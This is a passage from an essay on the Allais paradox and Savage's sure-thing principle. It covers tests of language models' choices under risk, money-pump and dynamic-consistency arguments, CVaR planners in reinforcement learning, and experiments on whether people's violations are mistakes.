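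A model's answer to Newcomb's problem also doesn't show whether it would check Pearl's condition in more ordinary cases. A tester could find out by giving the model both the doctor's decision and the gambler's decision from the 200 patient records, stating the same assumption about severity in the prompt. A model that applies the condition correctly should answer the two differently.

### What each study can detect

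The studies differ so much in their questions that their violation rates are not comparable:

| Study | Models | What the questions can detect |
|---|---|---|
| *A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT* | GPT-3.5 | Violations of independence |
| Puutio and Do | GPT-4o and three others | Violations of independence |
| Bini and colleagues | 12 models, up to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | Human-like answers and errors in beliefs |
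| Tak and colleagues | Small open-weight models | Basic consistency and closeness to expected money |
| Ge and colleagues | 20 models, including GPT-5.1 | Closeness to expected money; effects of order and wording |
| Buchanan and Foster | 12 models | Effects of order and of extra options |
| Ford and colleagues | Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Inconsistent values without uncertainty |
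| Deng and colleagues | Four models, including GPT-5.4-mini | The sure-thing principle, scored by likeness to people |

The two studies that used Allais problems to test independence used older models, and the evidence on reasoning models comes mostly from choices about money. A model that always chooses the option with the higher average payoff passes every test of P2, but it may not apply the same rule when the consequences are harder to add up. None of these choices had real consequences for the models, and Zhou and Ackerman found that a model's stated preferences may not affect how hard it works.

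The repair-budget questions would show whether models apply the rule to more than money. A model that maximises the average number of repaired homes should switch from Alder to Birch when Birch can repair 55 homes with new-style parts, where the two averages are equal (0.10 × 55 = 0.11 × 50). If it switches at 55 in all four questions, it is probably treating homes as reasoning models treat dollars. If it switches at 70 in all four, it is more cautious but equally consistent. A model shows the Allais pattern if it switches at 70 when the association's own crew may repair 50 homes, but at 55 when those homes would otherwise stay cold.

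## What a violation costs over several steps

Someone with the Allais preferences takes gamble I over II and gamble IV over III, and neither choice makes them worse off in their own view. Violating the principle can leave them worse off when a decision comes in stages, because they may make a plan and later want to abandon it.

### Two trees with the same later choice

We can split Savage's draw into two stages. First, the person learns only whether their ticket is one of the 89 shared tickets (12 to 100). If it is, the game ends. If it is one of tickets 1 to 11, they choose between $500,000 and a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. A decision tree is a diagram of choices and chance events like these. We call this one the rich tree if the shared tickets pay $500,000, and the poor tree if they pay nothing.

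| | Tickets 12–100 | Plan to take the money on 1–11 | Plan to gamble on 1–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich tree | $500,000 | Same as gamble I | Same as gamble II |
| Poor tree | $0 | Same as gamble III | Same as gamble IV |

Someone with the Allais preferences plans to take the money in the rich tree and to gamble in the poor tree. But once they learn that the ticket is between 1 and 11, the two trees offer the same options. If they then decide again, considering only what can still happen, they will make the same choice in both trees, so they must abandon their plan in one of them.

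Which plan they abandon depends on their other preferences. Take Cora, who follows rank-dependent utility with the weighting function used earlier, w(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p, and values $2,500,000 at 1.1 times as much as $500,000:

| | Take the money | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Rich tree, beforehand | 1 | 0.955 |
| Poor tree, beforehand | 0.149 | 0.154 |
| Either tree, knowing the ticket is 1–11 | 1 | 0.868 × 1.1 = 0.955 |

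Cora keeps her plan in the rich tree but abandons it in the poor tree. Someone who valued the top prize at 1.2 would gamble in both trees, since the later gamble would be worth 0.868 × 1.2 = 1.04 to them. They would therefore abandon their plan in the rich tree and keep it in the poor tree.

Many people may never make a plan that conflicts with their later choice, since most of Kahneman and Tversky's respondents planned for their two-stage game as if they had already reached the second stage. So a tester can't assume that a subject who shows the Allais pattern with plain probabilities will change plans in a staged game.

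### Charging for a change of mind

Suppose that Cora plans to gamble in the poor tree, and that switching to the money later costs $100. If the ticket is between 1 and 11, she pays:

| Ticket | Gamble III | Gamble IV | Cora, after switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $499,900 |
| 2–11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $499,900 |
| 12–100 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If she had planned to take the money from the start, she would have been $100 better off on 11 tickets and no worse off on the rest. But she isn't guaranteed a loss, because she pays nothing on the other 89 tickets, and on ticket 1 she does far better than if she had kept to her plan.

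A person with cyclic preferences can do much worse. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a new professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. A corrupt dean charges $20 for each swap, from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A. The professor ends up with the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the swaps.

Someone could also charge Cora twice. She begins with gamble III and pays $100 to swap it for IV. If the ticket turns out to be between 1 and 11, she pays another $100 to switch to the money. She ends up with the prizes of gamble III minus $200 if she makes the second switch and minus $100 otherwise, so she loses on every ticket. But if Cora knows both offers are coming, she will see that the first swap leads to a sure loss and refuse it. Looking ahead also protects the professor from the dean's simple scheme. Gustafsson accepts this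 defence. He thinks a money pump reveals irrationality only if the victim knows the whole scheme in advance, since anyone can lose to someone who knows more.

He therefore designed schemes that work on people who look ahead. Suppose Cora holds gamble IV and knows that she will be able to switch to the money for free if the ticket is between 1 and 11. She predicts that she will switch, which would turn her gamble into III. So if someone offers to make gamble IV final for $100, she accepts, even though she could keep it for free by refusing both offers.

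Another of Gustafsson's schemes, a variation on Raiffa's coin argument, works whatever the person would do at the later choice. Cora tosses a coin and gets gamble III on heads or gamble II on tails. Before the ticket draw, she can pay $200 to swap III for IV, or II for I, and she would make either swap. But her overall chances are the same with or without the swaps: 50% for $500,000, 5% for $2,500,000 and 45% for nothing. Since swapping would cost her $200 without improving those chances, she pays $100 before the toss to avoid the offers, though again she could have refused everything and paid nothing.

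These schemes leave Cora with a loss on every ticket compared with another plan open to her, but her loss is more limited than the professor's. To make gamble IV final, she will pay at most what holding IV instead of III is worth to her, and after that she has no reason to pay again. Gustafsson shows that an exploiter can extend a scheme against circular preferences until the victim pays over $1,000,000, as long as small changes in wealth don't alter the preferences.

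One could object that Cora's payment is sensible, because she can't make her future self refuse the money. Gustafsson agrees that the payment is rational given her preferences, but he argues against the preferences that make it necessary.

### Turning down free information

Cora can also lose out without anyone charging her, by refusing free information. Suppose she must choose between gambles III and IV, and someone offers to tell her first whether the ticket is between 1 and 11. If she accepts, she will take the money whenever there is a choice to make, which amounts to choosing gamble III, worth 0.149. If she refuses, she can choose gamble IV, worth 0.154, so she refuses.

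*Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* (Wakker, 1988) showed that, given some other assumptions, anyone who violates the independence axiom will refuse free information in some situation. For the argument to apply to Cora, she only has to foresee what she will choose later. She does not have to approve of that choice or keep to a plan.

Wakker had to assume that the news would not frighten her, change what she wants or make the problem easier to think about. He admitted that this could look circular, since a defender of the axiom can blame every apparent violation on a broken assumption. He therefore suggested that readers might take the paper as a proposal about how to set up decision theory. In *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel (1989) pointed out that the argument assumes that mixing two lotteries just means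 multiplying out their probabilities, so it need not apply to a person who cares how many stages a draw has. A defender of the Allais preferences can also reply that whatever makes those preferences reasonable makes refusing the information reasonable too.

The problem arises with partial information. Schlee proved in *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory* that perfect information never has negative value for someone who satisfies a weak dominance axiom. If Cora could learn the exact ticket number, she would take the money on ticket 1 and the bigger prize on tickets 2 to 11. On every ticket, this plan is at least as good as either gamble, and it is worth 0.163 to her.

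### Hammond's argument from decision trees

The economist Peter Hammond used decision trees to argue for the sure-thing principle itself. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, complained that people who reject expected utility risk revising their plans "even though nothing unforeseen has happened". His argument uses two conditions:

- What a person does at any point in a tree is what they would do if the tree began there.
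- What a person ends up with depends on which results they could have achieved, not on the order in which choices and chance events come.

Together these conditions rule out the Allais pattern. Suppose someone chooses III over IV in advance. The second condition requires them to take the money in the poor tree too, since both problems offer the same possible results. The first condition then requires them to take it if they start out knowing that the ticket is between 1 and 11, and therefore in the rich tree as well. The second condition then requires them to choose I over II. The same steps work in reverse, so the person must choose either I and III or II and IV.

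*Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond, 2022) restates the argument in terms of regret, an idea taken from Savage's explanation of his own mistake in the Allais problem. In Savage's example, a man buying a car for $2,134.56 may add a radio because the new price, $2,228.41, seems hardly different. He then realises that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already had the car. Hammond proved that a person can behave in every finite decision tree so that they always end up with something their preferences would select from everything achievable if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy both the independence axiom and a strict form of the sure-thing principle.

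Hammond allows people to revise their plans at every step and counts only their actual moves. But he requires good behaviour in every finite tree, including trees that a particular person will never face. If nobody ever offers Cora a staged choice, she has the preferences that Hammond criticises but loses nothing by them.

### Keeping the plan or planning around it

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argued that a risk someone has already borne still counts, even if it came to nothing. He therefore rejected the idea that a person should decide as if the tree began at the current point. When Cora reaches the later choice in the poor tree, she has already faced an 89% chance of winning nothing. She can still compare the options as parts of the whole lottery, 0.149 against 0.154, and gamble as planned. *Nash Equilibrium with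 Non-Expected Utility* explains that deriving later preferences from earlier ones in this way guarantees that the person keeps to the plan.

Machina's example is a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin than simply give the treat to either child. If Abigail wins the toss, the mother doesn't want to toss again, even though she again has to choose between giving the treat to one child and tossing a coin. Gustafsson replies that Abigail getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from Abigail getting it by favouritism, so the mother need not care about risks that are over. This explains the mother's behaviour well, but it is less clear what the corresponding difference would be for Cora, who gets the same $500,000 in either tree. Machina's approach also needs a point from which to start counting past risks, since everyone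 has already survived countless risks.

The philosopher Edward McClennen recommended resolute choice, which means keeping to a plan even if you would have chosen differently without it. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), he identified a key step in Hammond's argument, the claim that a tree's structure must not affect what people end up with. A resolute Cora can accept this claim. She gambles in the poor tree because she planned to, and she pays nobody.

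Gustafsson examined six ways of being resolute and rejected them all as replies to money pumps. If Cora still prefers the money when the time comes, keeping to the plan means acting against her preference. If making the plan changes her preference, she escapes only by giving up the preferences she was trying to defend. If making the plan leaves her unable to switch, she had an option that the original problem did not include, and someone could charge her for using it. She might instead value keeping to her plans for its own sake. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational once the reasons for the plan have gone, but he acknowledges that his objection restricts what people may care about, which purely formal decision theory does not do.

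A sophisticated chooser correctly predicts her later choices and picks the best plan that she will actually carry out. In the poor tree, a sophisticated Cora expects to take the money and accepts that she will end up with gamble III. She pays to bind herself and refuses free information. She also breaks Hammond's condition about order, because she chooses gamble IV if she can commit in advance but ends up with III if she can't.

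Violating P2 has another disadvantage, which affects both resolute and sophisticated choosers. Someone who obeys P2 can ignore whatever two plans have in common and deal with one part of a problem at a time. The philosopher Rachael Briggs argued that people who maximise risk-weighted expected utility, a form of rank-dependent utility, lose this way of simplifying decisions. Lara Buchak, who defends the theory, maintains that such people are rational but grants that their way of choosing has some disadvantages.

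### A planner that averages its worst outcomes

Engineers sometimes build these preferences into software deliberately. In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions to take from the rewards it receives, usually to maximise its average total reward. A program can achieve a good average and still occasionally cause a disaster. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, mention software that looks for the shortest surgical path to an organ but should avoid paths too close to an artery or a nerve.

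For such tasks, designers often maximise conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst x% of outcomes, where the designers choose x. At 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as x shrinks towards zero, it approaches the worst possible outcome. Banking regulators also use CVaR. Maximising expected utility can produce caution too, but designers must then decide how much every outcome is worth, whereas CVaR only requires them to choose a percentage.

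Suppose a planner maximises the average of its worst 60% of outcomes, and event E has a probability of 0.5. If E happens, option f pays 4, while option g pays 10 or 0 on a coin toss. If E does not happen, both pay 100.

f, knowing that E happened: 4

g, knowing that E happened: (0.5 × 0 + 0.1 × 10) / 0.6 = 1.67

f, beforehand: (0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × 100) / 0.6 = 20

g, beforehand: (0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.1 × 100) / 0.6 = 20.83

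The planner prefers f if it knows that E happened and is indifferent if it knows that E did not happen, but it prefers g before it knows which. If both options pay 0 outside E, its preference beforehand switches to f, by 0.67 to 0, so it also violates P2.

The common consequence changes how much of E falls within the worst 60% of outcomes. When both options pay 100 outside E, all the outcomes under E fall within the worst 60%, so the planner compares the options' average payoffs under E, 4 and 5. When both pay 0 outside E, those zeros fill most of the worst 60%, so only the worst fifth of outcomes under E counts. If the planner knows that E happened, the worst three fifths count.

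The planner also fails the original form of the businessman's test. If f pays 101 outside E while g still pays 100, f is strictly better whether or not E happens, but beforehand the planner values f at 20.17 and g at 20.83.

If the planner recalculates at each step, it will choose g, then switch to f if it learns that E happened. With a switching fee of 1, it ends up with 3 or 100, which it would have valued at 19.17 beforehand. That is worse than choosing f from the start. If it could foresee the switch, it would pay up to 0.83 to lock in g. It would also refuse free news about E, for the same reason Cora refuses news about the ticket.

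### How designers handle the inconsistency

One remedy gives the planner a memory. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev showed in 2000 that CVaR depends on a threshold b. For payoffs, their formula is:

CVaR = the maximum, over every b, of b − (average shortfall below b) / share

In the example, the best threshold when both options pay 100 outside E is b = 100. If the planner remembers this threshold after learning that E happened, it can choose the option with the smaller average shortfall. The average shortfall is 100 − 4 = 96 for f and ½ × 100 + ½ × 90 = 95 for g, so the planner keeps to g. When both options pay 0 outside E, the best threshold is 4 and the average shortfalls are 0 for f and 2 for g, so the planner keeps to f.

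*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses this method for longer tasks. The agent keeps track of how much it still needs by subtracting each reward it receives from the threshold. This resembles Machina's proposal, with one number representing the risks already borne. While b is fixed, the agent maximises expected utility, with the shortfall counting as a loss, so it satisfies P2. The violation arises because changing the common consequence changes b. An agent that lost its memory between steps would start switching again.

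Tracking a running total can require a lot of computation because the total can take any value. In 2015, Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed having the planner track the share instead, which always lies between 0 and 1. In the example, the share starts at 60% and, once E happens, becomes 100% in one problem and 20% in the other. Many others built on this method before Jia Lin Hau and colleagues found cases in 2023 where it failed to choose the best plan. Godbout and Durand traced these failures to inconsistent assignments of shares to later situations. They also proved that in some problems no single policy of this kind is best for every starting share, and recommend training a separate policy for each level of caution.

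The alternative is to change the objective. *Nested* CVaR works backwards through the tree and applies the 60% rule at each step. In the example, it first values f at 4 and g at 1.67 if E happens. It then puts these values into the earlier step:

f: (0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × 100) / 0.6 = 20

g: (0.5 × 1.67 + 0.1 × 100) / 0.6 = 18.06

The planner now prefers f both beforehand and afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) gives a definition of time consistency close to Savage's informal principle. Under this definition, if two plans have the same cost at the current step, and one will look no riskier than the other at the next step whatever happens, then that plan must also look no riskier now.

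However, 18.06 is no longer the average of the worst 60% of final outcomes. It is lower than 20.83 only because the planner learns whether E occurred before the coin is tossed. If it learned both results at once, there would be just one step, and the nested planner would choose g. It therefore behaves like a sophisticated chooser, because it never departs from its plans later, but its decisions depend on the order of events.

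| Planner | E and the coin revealed together | Plan if E is revealed first | Choice once E has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculates CVaR at each step | g | g | f |
| Remembers its threshold | g | g | g |
| Uses nested CVaR | g | f | f |

The better remedy depends on the purpose. A fund judged on its year-end result may want the planner that remembers its threshold. The nested version is easier to defend if someone must justify each later decision by the risks that remain. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) compares the two approaches for hedging, in which traders offset financial risks. It cites a proof that the committed strategy is also time-consistent under a CVaR whose share varies over time, but notes that finding the right sequence of shares is difficult.

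*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) describes a popular family of methods. Shiau Hong Lim and Ilyas Malik showed in 2022 that these methods can learn policies that are best by neither the original measure nor the nested one. A tester therefore can't rely on the designers' stated objective. Running the example twice, once with E revealed first and once with everything revealed together, would show which row of the table the program's choices match.

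Such a test needs carefully chosen payoffs, because a CVaR planner may be exactly indifferent between options that look very different. If the planner in the example has a threshold of 100 and has already received 100, it has no shortfall left to avoid, so an extra 5 is worth nothing to it. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) found that these ties also slow learning, and recommends adding a small weight on the ordinary average. Without that weight, the planner may pick either option at random, and Savage's small bonus won't reveal the indifference, because the planner doesn't value the bonus either.

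## Deciding whether a violation is a mistake

A planner that maximises CVaR violates P2 because its designers gave it an objective that does. Nobody writes down a person's objective, so when someone chooses gambles I and IV, it is harder to tell whether they have made a mistake or are choosing what they want. The economist Itzhak Gilboa suggested letting the chooser judge, so that a way of choosing is rational for someone if they would not want to change it after hearing it analysed. Savage had applied a similar test to himself long before, and he wanted to change his choices.

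### Savage's correction

Allais gave Savage the two choices during a lunch break at the Paris meeting in May 1952, and Savage picked I and IV. He later rewrote the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets and reasoned roughly as follows. In either choice, his pick makes no difference if the ticket drawn is numbered 12 to 100, so he only has to consider tickets 1 to 11. For those tickets, both choices are between keeping a gift of $500,000 and trading it for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He found that he would keep the gift, so he stayed with gamble I and switched from IV to III, although he still felt drawn to IV.

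Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, examined this reasoning step by step. They point out that the "error" Savage said he had corrected was his preference for gamble IV, not the conflict between his two choices. The ticket table rules out making both choices, but which one to give up depends on the person's own taste. Someone who would rather gamble with the gift could follow the same steps, keep IV and give up I.

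Savage had not misread anything at lunch. Allais had told him every prize and probability, and Savage's own theory requires no other information about the gambles. Savage applied the sure-thing principle directly, rather than arguing that he must obey P2 because rationality requires it. He reasoned that III is better if the ticket is between 1 and 11 and that the choice makes no difference otherwise, so III is better. This left him with two opposite preferences about the same pair of gambles, and the older one faded.

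The reasoning doesn't determine which of the two should fade. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that Savage trusted the new preference because he thought the ticket table was a good way to look at the problem. That was natural for someone whose theory consists of acts, states and consequences. Another person could accept every step, notice the contradiction and go back to IV, particularly after seeing the plain probabilities again.

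Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, took a similar view of expected utility in general. He described an expected-utility analysis as an argument by analogy, which compares a decision to a gambler's choice in a pure game of chance. He held that the analogy is not always convincing and that another argument is sometimes better. The analogy is very close in the Allais problem, which is already a game of chance, so Savage's correction is about as strong as an argument of this kind can be. The analogy is looser for the businessman whose decision involves an election.

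Savage also assumed that only the probabilities of the prizes matter, so the tickets don't change the problem. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests that the two men's dispute could depend on this assumption and on transitivity. Regret and salience theories drop the assumption about probabilities.

### Allais's reply

Allais did not consider these violations mistakes, because he thought a prudent person could reasonably want security, especially when a large sum is certain or nearly so. On this view, tickets 12 to 100 matter because they let a person be certain of half a million dollars in the first choice, whereas neither option in the second choice offers security.

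Allais explained the axiom's intuitive appeal by saying that many people accept it because "they do not realize all the implications" (quoted in *A Million for Sure*). He treated the choice as a reason to correct the principle, whereas Savage used the principle to correct a choice.

Neither argument should persuade someone who already holds the other view. Savage begins by setting aside the 89 shared tickets, which Allais says a prudent person need not do. Allais assumes that certainty deserves extra weight, beyond what the utilities of the prizes give it. But most people start out committed to neither view, so experimenters can show them both arguments and see what they choose.

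### People who hear the arguments

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether arguments would change people's choices, using 29 people and imaginary prizes. At first, 59% gave the Allais pattern, which violates P2, and the others took the safer gamble both times. The violators then read a case for Savage's position by a fictional Dr S, and the others read a case for Allais's position by a fictional Dr A. Most people in both groups kept their original choices. Dr A was slightly more persuasive, but the groups were too small for the difference to mean much.

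Humphrey and Kruse (2024) repeated the experiment with 147 people, real payments and a display of numbered tickets. Everyone again read the argument against their own choices:

| First choices | Argument they read | Switched as the argument recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed P2 (87 people) | Allais's | 31 (36%) |
| Violated P2 (60 people) | Savage's | 32 (53%) |

After the arguments, the number of people violating P2 hardly changed, going from 60 to 61. But the violations had been split fairly evenly between the Allais pattern and its reverse, and now 50 people gave the Allais pattern and only 11 the reverse. Half of the people who switched to obeying P2 had started with the reverse pattern, which none of the arguments defended.

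Humphrey and Kruse concluded that violating the principle can be reasonable. Their result shows that explaining the principle does not make everyone obey it. It is weaker evidence that Allais has the better argument, because more people read his argument than Savage's, and a larger share of Savage's readers changed their answers. All 147 participants read one of the two arguments, so we also can't tell how many would have changed their answers just from being asked again.

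Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, reached a conclusion closer to Savage's. They first asked 110 people, mostly students, whether they wanted various rules to choose between lotteries for them. One was the independence axiom, explained with coloured circles standing for unknown lotteries. Anyone who accepted a rule might be paid according to what it picked. The participants then chose between lotteries themselves. If their choices broke a rule they had accepted, they could change the choices, give up the rule or keep both.

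83% of people accepted the independence axiom, and 75% of those people then broke it. Accepting a rule did not make people any more likely to follow it. Across all six standard rules, people later changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of violations and gave up the rule in only 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck therefore interpreted many violations as mistakes.

The evidence for the independence axiom is less clear than these totals suggest. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered people its opposite, a nonsensical rule under which someone who prefers L to M must choose the mixture with M. Only 14% accepted it. They repeated this part of the study with 500 people online, where 75% accepted the axiom and 25% its opposite. When people's choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted, they responded as follows (a few changed their choices but still broke the rule):

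| Rule and setting | Left the conflict | Gave up the rule | Changed choices to fit the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| Opposite rule, laboratory | 38% | 28% | 24% |
| Independence, online | 40% | 24% | 31% |
| Opposite rule, online | 41% | 22% | 31% |

Online participants were just as willing to change their choices to fit the nonsensical rule as to fit the axiom. Those who accepted the nonsensical rule had probably understood less to begin with, so they are not directly comparable to those who accepted the axiom. Even so, changing a choice to fit a rule may show only that someone defers to rules. People who did worse on a test of careful thinking were also more likely to change their choices than to give up the axiom, while people who did better were about equally likely to do either.

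### Why the experiments disagree

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's design. They left out the nonsensical rules, whose presence may have made the standard rules look better by comparison. They called each rule a "choice assistant" and did not tell people that their choices were inconsistent with it. People also reviewed all their choices related to a rule together, whether or not they had broken it.

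One of the rules was branch independence, which is P2 for lotteries with known probabilities. Of 237 people, 40% wanted an assistant that followed it. Herweg and colleagues called a violation intentional if the person ended up rejecting the assistant and keeping choices that broke its rule, and a mistake if the person ended up accepting the assistant and changing the choices to fit. By these definitions, 58 people violated branch independence intentionally and six did so by mistake.

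Part of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave people a chance to revise only if they had accepted the rule at the start, which excluded anyone who had always rejected it. When Herweg and colleagues applied the same restriction to their own data, the intentional share for branch independence fell from 91% to 62.5%. How the lotteries were displayed mattered less. The intentional share was still 86.5% in another group that saw them in Nielsen and Rehbeck's format.

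The new definition has the opposite bias. A person might turn down the assistant because they like making their own decisions, or because they expect to follow the rule without help. If they then break the rule and don't bother to change anything, the definition counts them as an intentional violator. In about 90% of cases, people never changed their minds about an assistant, so the definition could easily inflate the intentional share.

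The questions also differed. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked whether people liked a general rule, before they had seen a case in which they might want to break it. Slovic and Tversky showed people a particular case and gave them a reason to change. Someone can like the rule in general and still want an exception for half a million dollars, as Allais would have predicted. Together, the results suggest that some violations are mistakes by the chooser's own standards and many are not, and that the proportions depend heavily on how researchers ask. A tester therefore can't assume that a particular subject's violation is a mistake, or that it isn't.

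### Defence by redescription

The Allais chooser may have a better defence than a taste for certainty. Getting nothing after turning down a certain $500,000 might be worse than getting nothing after turning down only a chance of it. If so, Savage was wrong to write "$0" for ticket 1 under both gamble II and gamble IV, and P2 doesn't apply.

We can work out how much worse it would have to be. As before, let u($0) = 0, u($500,000) = 1 and u($2,500,000) = 1.2, and let d be the extra pain of getting nothing after giving up a certainty:

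EU(II) = 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.89 × 1 − 0.01 × d = 1.01 − 0.01d

Gamble I is worth 1, so the person chooses it if d exceeds 1. This means the extra pain must be worse than missing out on the $500,000. If the top prize is worth only 1.15, d only needs to exceed 0.5. An ordinary amount of self-reproach could explain the Allais pattern in someone who was already nearly indifferent between the two gambles, but not in someone who values the top prize much more.

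The defence also depends on exactly what causes the pain. If the pain comes from learning that the other gamble would have paid, then, as regret theory predicts, there should be no Allais pattern when one draw settles both gambles. The defence then has to rely on the pain of having given up something that was certain in advance.

The usual objection is that redescription can excuse any violation. If "nothing, after turning down III" and "nothing, after turning down I" count as different consequences, so can "$500,000, when the other tickets also paid". No two problems would then share a consequence, so no choices could violate P2. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed limiting redescription by treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. A dislike of having been reckless might be such a difference,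 but the colour of the ticket would not.

Broome's rule gives the principle some content again, but testers must now decide which preferences are rational before they can say whether anyone has violated it, and Allais and Savage would have disagreed about that. Evidence from outside the disputed choice can help. Someone who really minds giving up a certainty should also avoid such situations elsewhere, for example by paying a little not to be offered gamble II at all.

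Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, formalise redescription. A counterfactual utility depends on both what the person gets and what they would have got from the other options. They proved that someone who maximises its expected value satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including independence, as long as each outcome lists what every option would have produced. The same person can violate the axioms if outcomes include only what actually happened. They also identified the extra axiom under which counterfactual utility reduces to ordinary utility.

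One example uses a formula for regret by the economist David Bell to explain the common-ratio problem, with prizes of $3,000 and $4,000 and separate draws. The formula adds 1 − exp(−λr) to the payoff, where r is how much more the chosen option paid than the other, and λ controls the strength of the regret. With λ at 0.003, for instance, the formula predicts the usual choices, but it also implies that getting nothing when the other option would have paid $4,000 feels as bad as losing about $163,000. Even the smallest value that works, about 0.0023, makes it feel like a loss of more than $10,000. A different formula might give more reasonable numbers, but the example shows why it's necessary to check whether a person could really have the feelings a utility function implies, as well as whether the function fits the choices.

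### Buchak's risk-weighted theory

Lara Buchak defends the Allais choices without redescribing their outcomes. Her theory has the same mathematics as rank-dependent utility, but she uses it to say how people may rationally choose, not to describe their errors. She replaces w with a function r that expresses the person's attitude to risk. A gamble's value is the utility of its worst result plus each successive improvement in utility, with each improvement weighted by r of the probability of getting at least that much.

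In an example from *REU Maximizers Choose Dominated Options*, Rhoda assigns a utility of 1,000 to the middle prize and 2,000 to the top prize. If r(p) = p², then:

V(I) = 1,000

V(II) = 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 = 990.1

V(III) = 0.11² × 1,000 = 12.1

V(IV) = 0.10² × 2,000 = 20

Rhoda chooses I and IV because she cares about how a gamble's possible results are spread, and especially about the worst ones. *On The Independence Axiom* notes that a person who gives up only the independence axiom can still rank all their options consistently. The previous section described what such a person may lose when a decision comes in stages.

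A critic can ask why the spread should matter when only one ticket will be drawn. Rhoda gives ticket 1 more weight in the first choice only because of what would have happened on tickets that nobody drew. Buchak answers that a person choosing now faces the whole gamble, and that pursuing one's aims well doesn't require any particular trade-off between a better worst case and a better average.

Rhoda's attitude to risk also makes her choices depend on whether she considers gambles separately or together. Suppose she can gain 3 units of utility or lose 2 on the toss of a fair coin. The gamble is worth −2 + 0.5² × 5 = −0.75 to her, so she refuses it. With r(p) = p², the value of any gamble equals the average of the worse of two independent draws from it. For 100 such tosses together, this is about +36. Rhoda would therefore refuse every toss if she considered them one at a time, but accept all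 100 as a package. She can avoid this by always considering all her risks together. But then she can't value any gamble until she knows what other risks she faces, and her attitude to risk affects small, independent decisions much less than it first seemed to.

### Levi's incomparable options

Levi keeps the independence axiom and explains the choices by saying that the chooser can't compare the options. Some people can't say how much more $2,500,000 is worth to them than $500,000. Suppose that $500,000 is worth 1 to someone who finds every value from 1.05 to 1.2 acceptable for $2,500,000. The lower values favour I over II and III over IV, while the higher values favour II and IV, so the person can't rank the options in either pair.

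In Levi's theory, they may then decide on another basis, such as avoiding the worst possible result. That favours gamble I, which always pays something. III and IV can both pay nothing, so this test doesn't settle the second choice, and they may choose the bigger prize. Helzner notes that the two options in such a case are incomparable rather than equally good, so the theory can't be reduced to a ranking of options.

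Savage's small bonus can help distinguish incomparable options from equally good ones. Someone indifferent between I and II should take II if we add $1,000 to each of its prizes, while someone who can't compare them may still take either gamble. Levi's explanation doesn't fit someone who firmly prefers I to II and IV to III and would pay to avoid a swap in either case.

The theory is also permissive enough that the same person could have chosen II and III, the reverse pattern, without violating the axiom. Independence holds for every acceptable set of values, but the choice still changes with the common consequence, because that consequence is what made gamble I secure. A client whose adviser chose this way might see little practical difference between Levi's explanation and an ordinary violation.

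### Choosing for other people

These defences concern people who choose for themselves. When an AI system manages money or arranges repairs, its choices usually affect someone else. It can't justify a violation by its own preference for security, only by the preferences of the people it acts for.

For a single client, the system should follow the client's attitude to risk, but it can't infer that attitude from a pair of conflicting choices. Dietrich and colleagues make this point about economists who hope to recover people's "true" preferences by removing their errors. If a client chose I and IV, nobody can tell from those choices alone which one to correct. The system would do better to show the client both the plain probabilities and the ticket table, briefly give the arguments on each side, and ask which choices to keep. Imposing P2 by default would be presumptuous, because only 40% of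 Herweg and colleagues' subjects wanted an assistant that followed it, while 83% wanted one that never picked an option with plainly worse chances.

Things are different when the results fall on a group. In the repair-budget test, suppose each contractor picks homes at random. With the crew as backup, a tenant has a 62.5% chance of getting heating if the system books Alder and about 63.1% if it books Birch. With no backup, the chances are about 6.9% and 7.5%. A tenant who cares only about their own heating prefers Birch both times, however cautious they are, because they either get heating or don't, and Birch gives them the better chance. A system that books Alder to avoid leaving all 80 homes cold is acting on a concern about the group as a whole. The housing association may well have that concern, but the caution of individual tenants doesn't justify it.

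Someone who acts for others may also have duties that affect how they should weigh outcomes. Koch and colleagues describe a judge deciding whether to release a suspect or require cash bail. Suppose that 5/6 of released suspects and 6/7 of those given bail are not rearrested before trial. If the two results are independent for each suspect, bail prevents rearrest for about 14% of suspects and causes it for about 12%. A judge who gives preventing a rearrest half as much weight as causing one should release the suspect, even though suspects given bail are rearrested less often.

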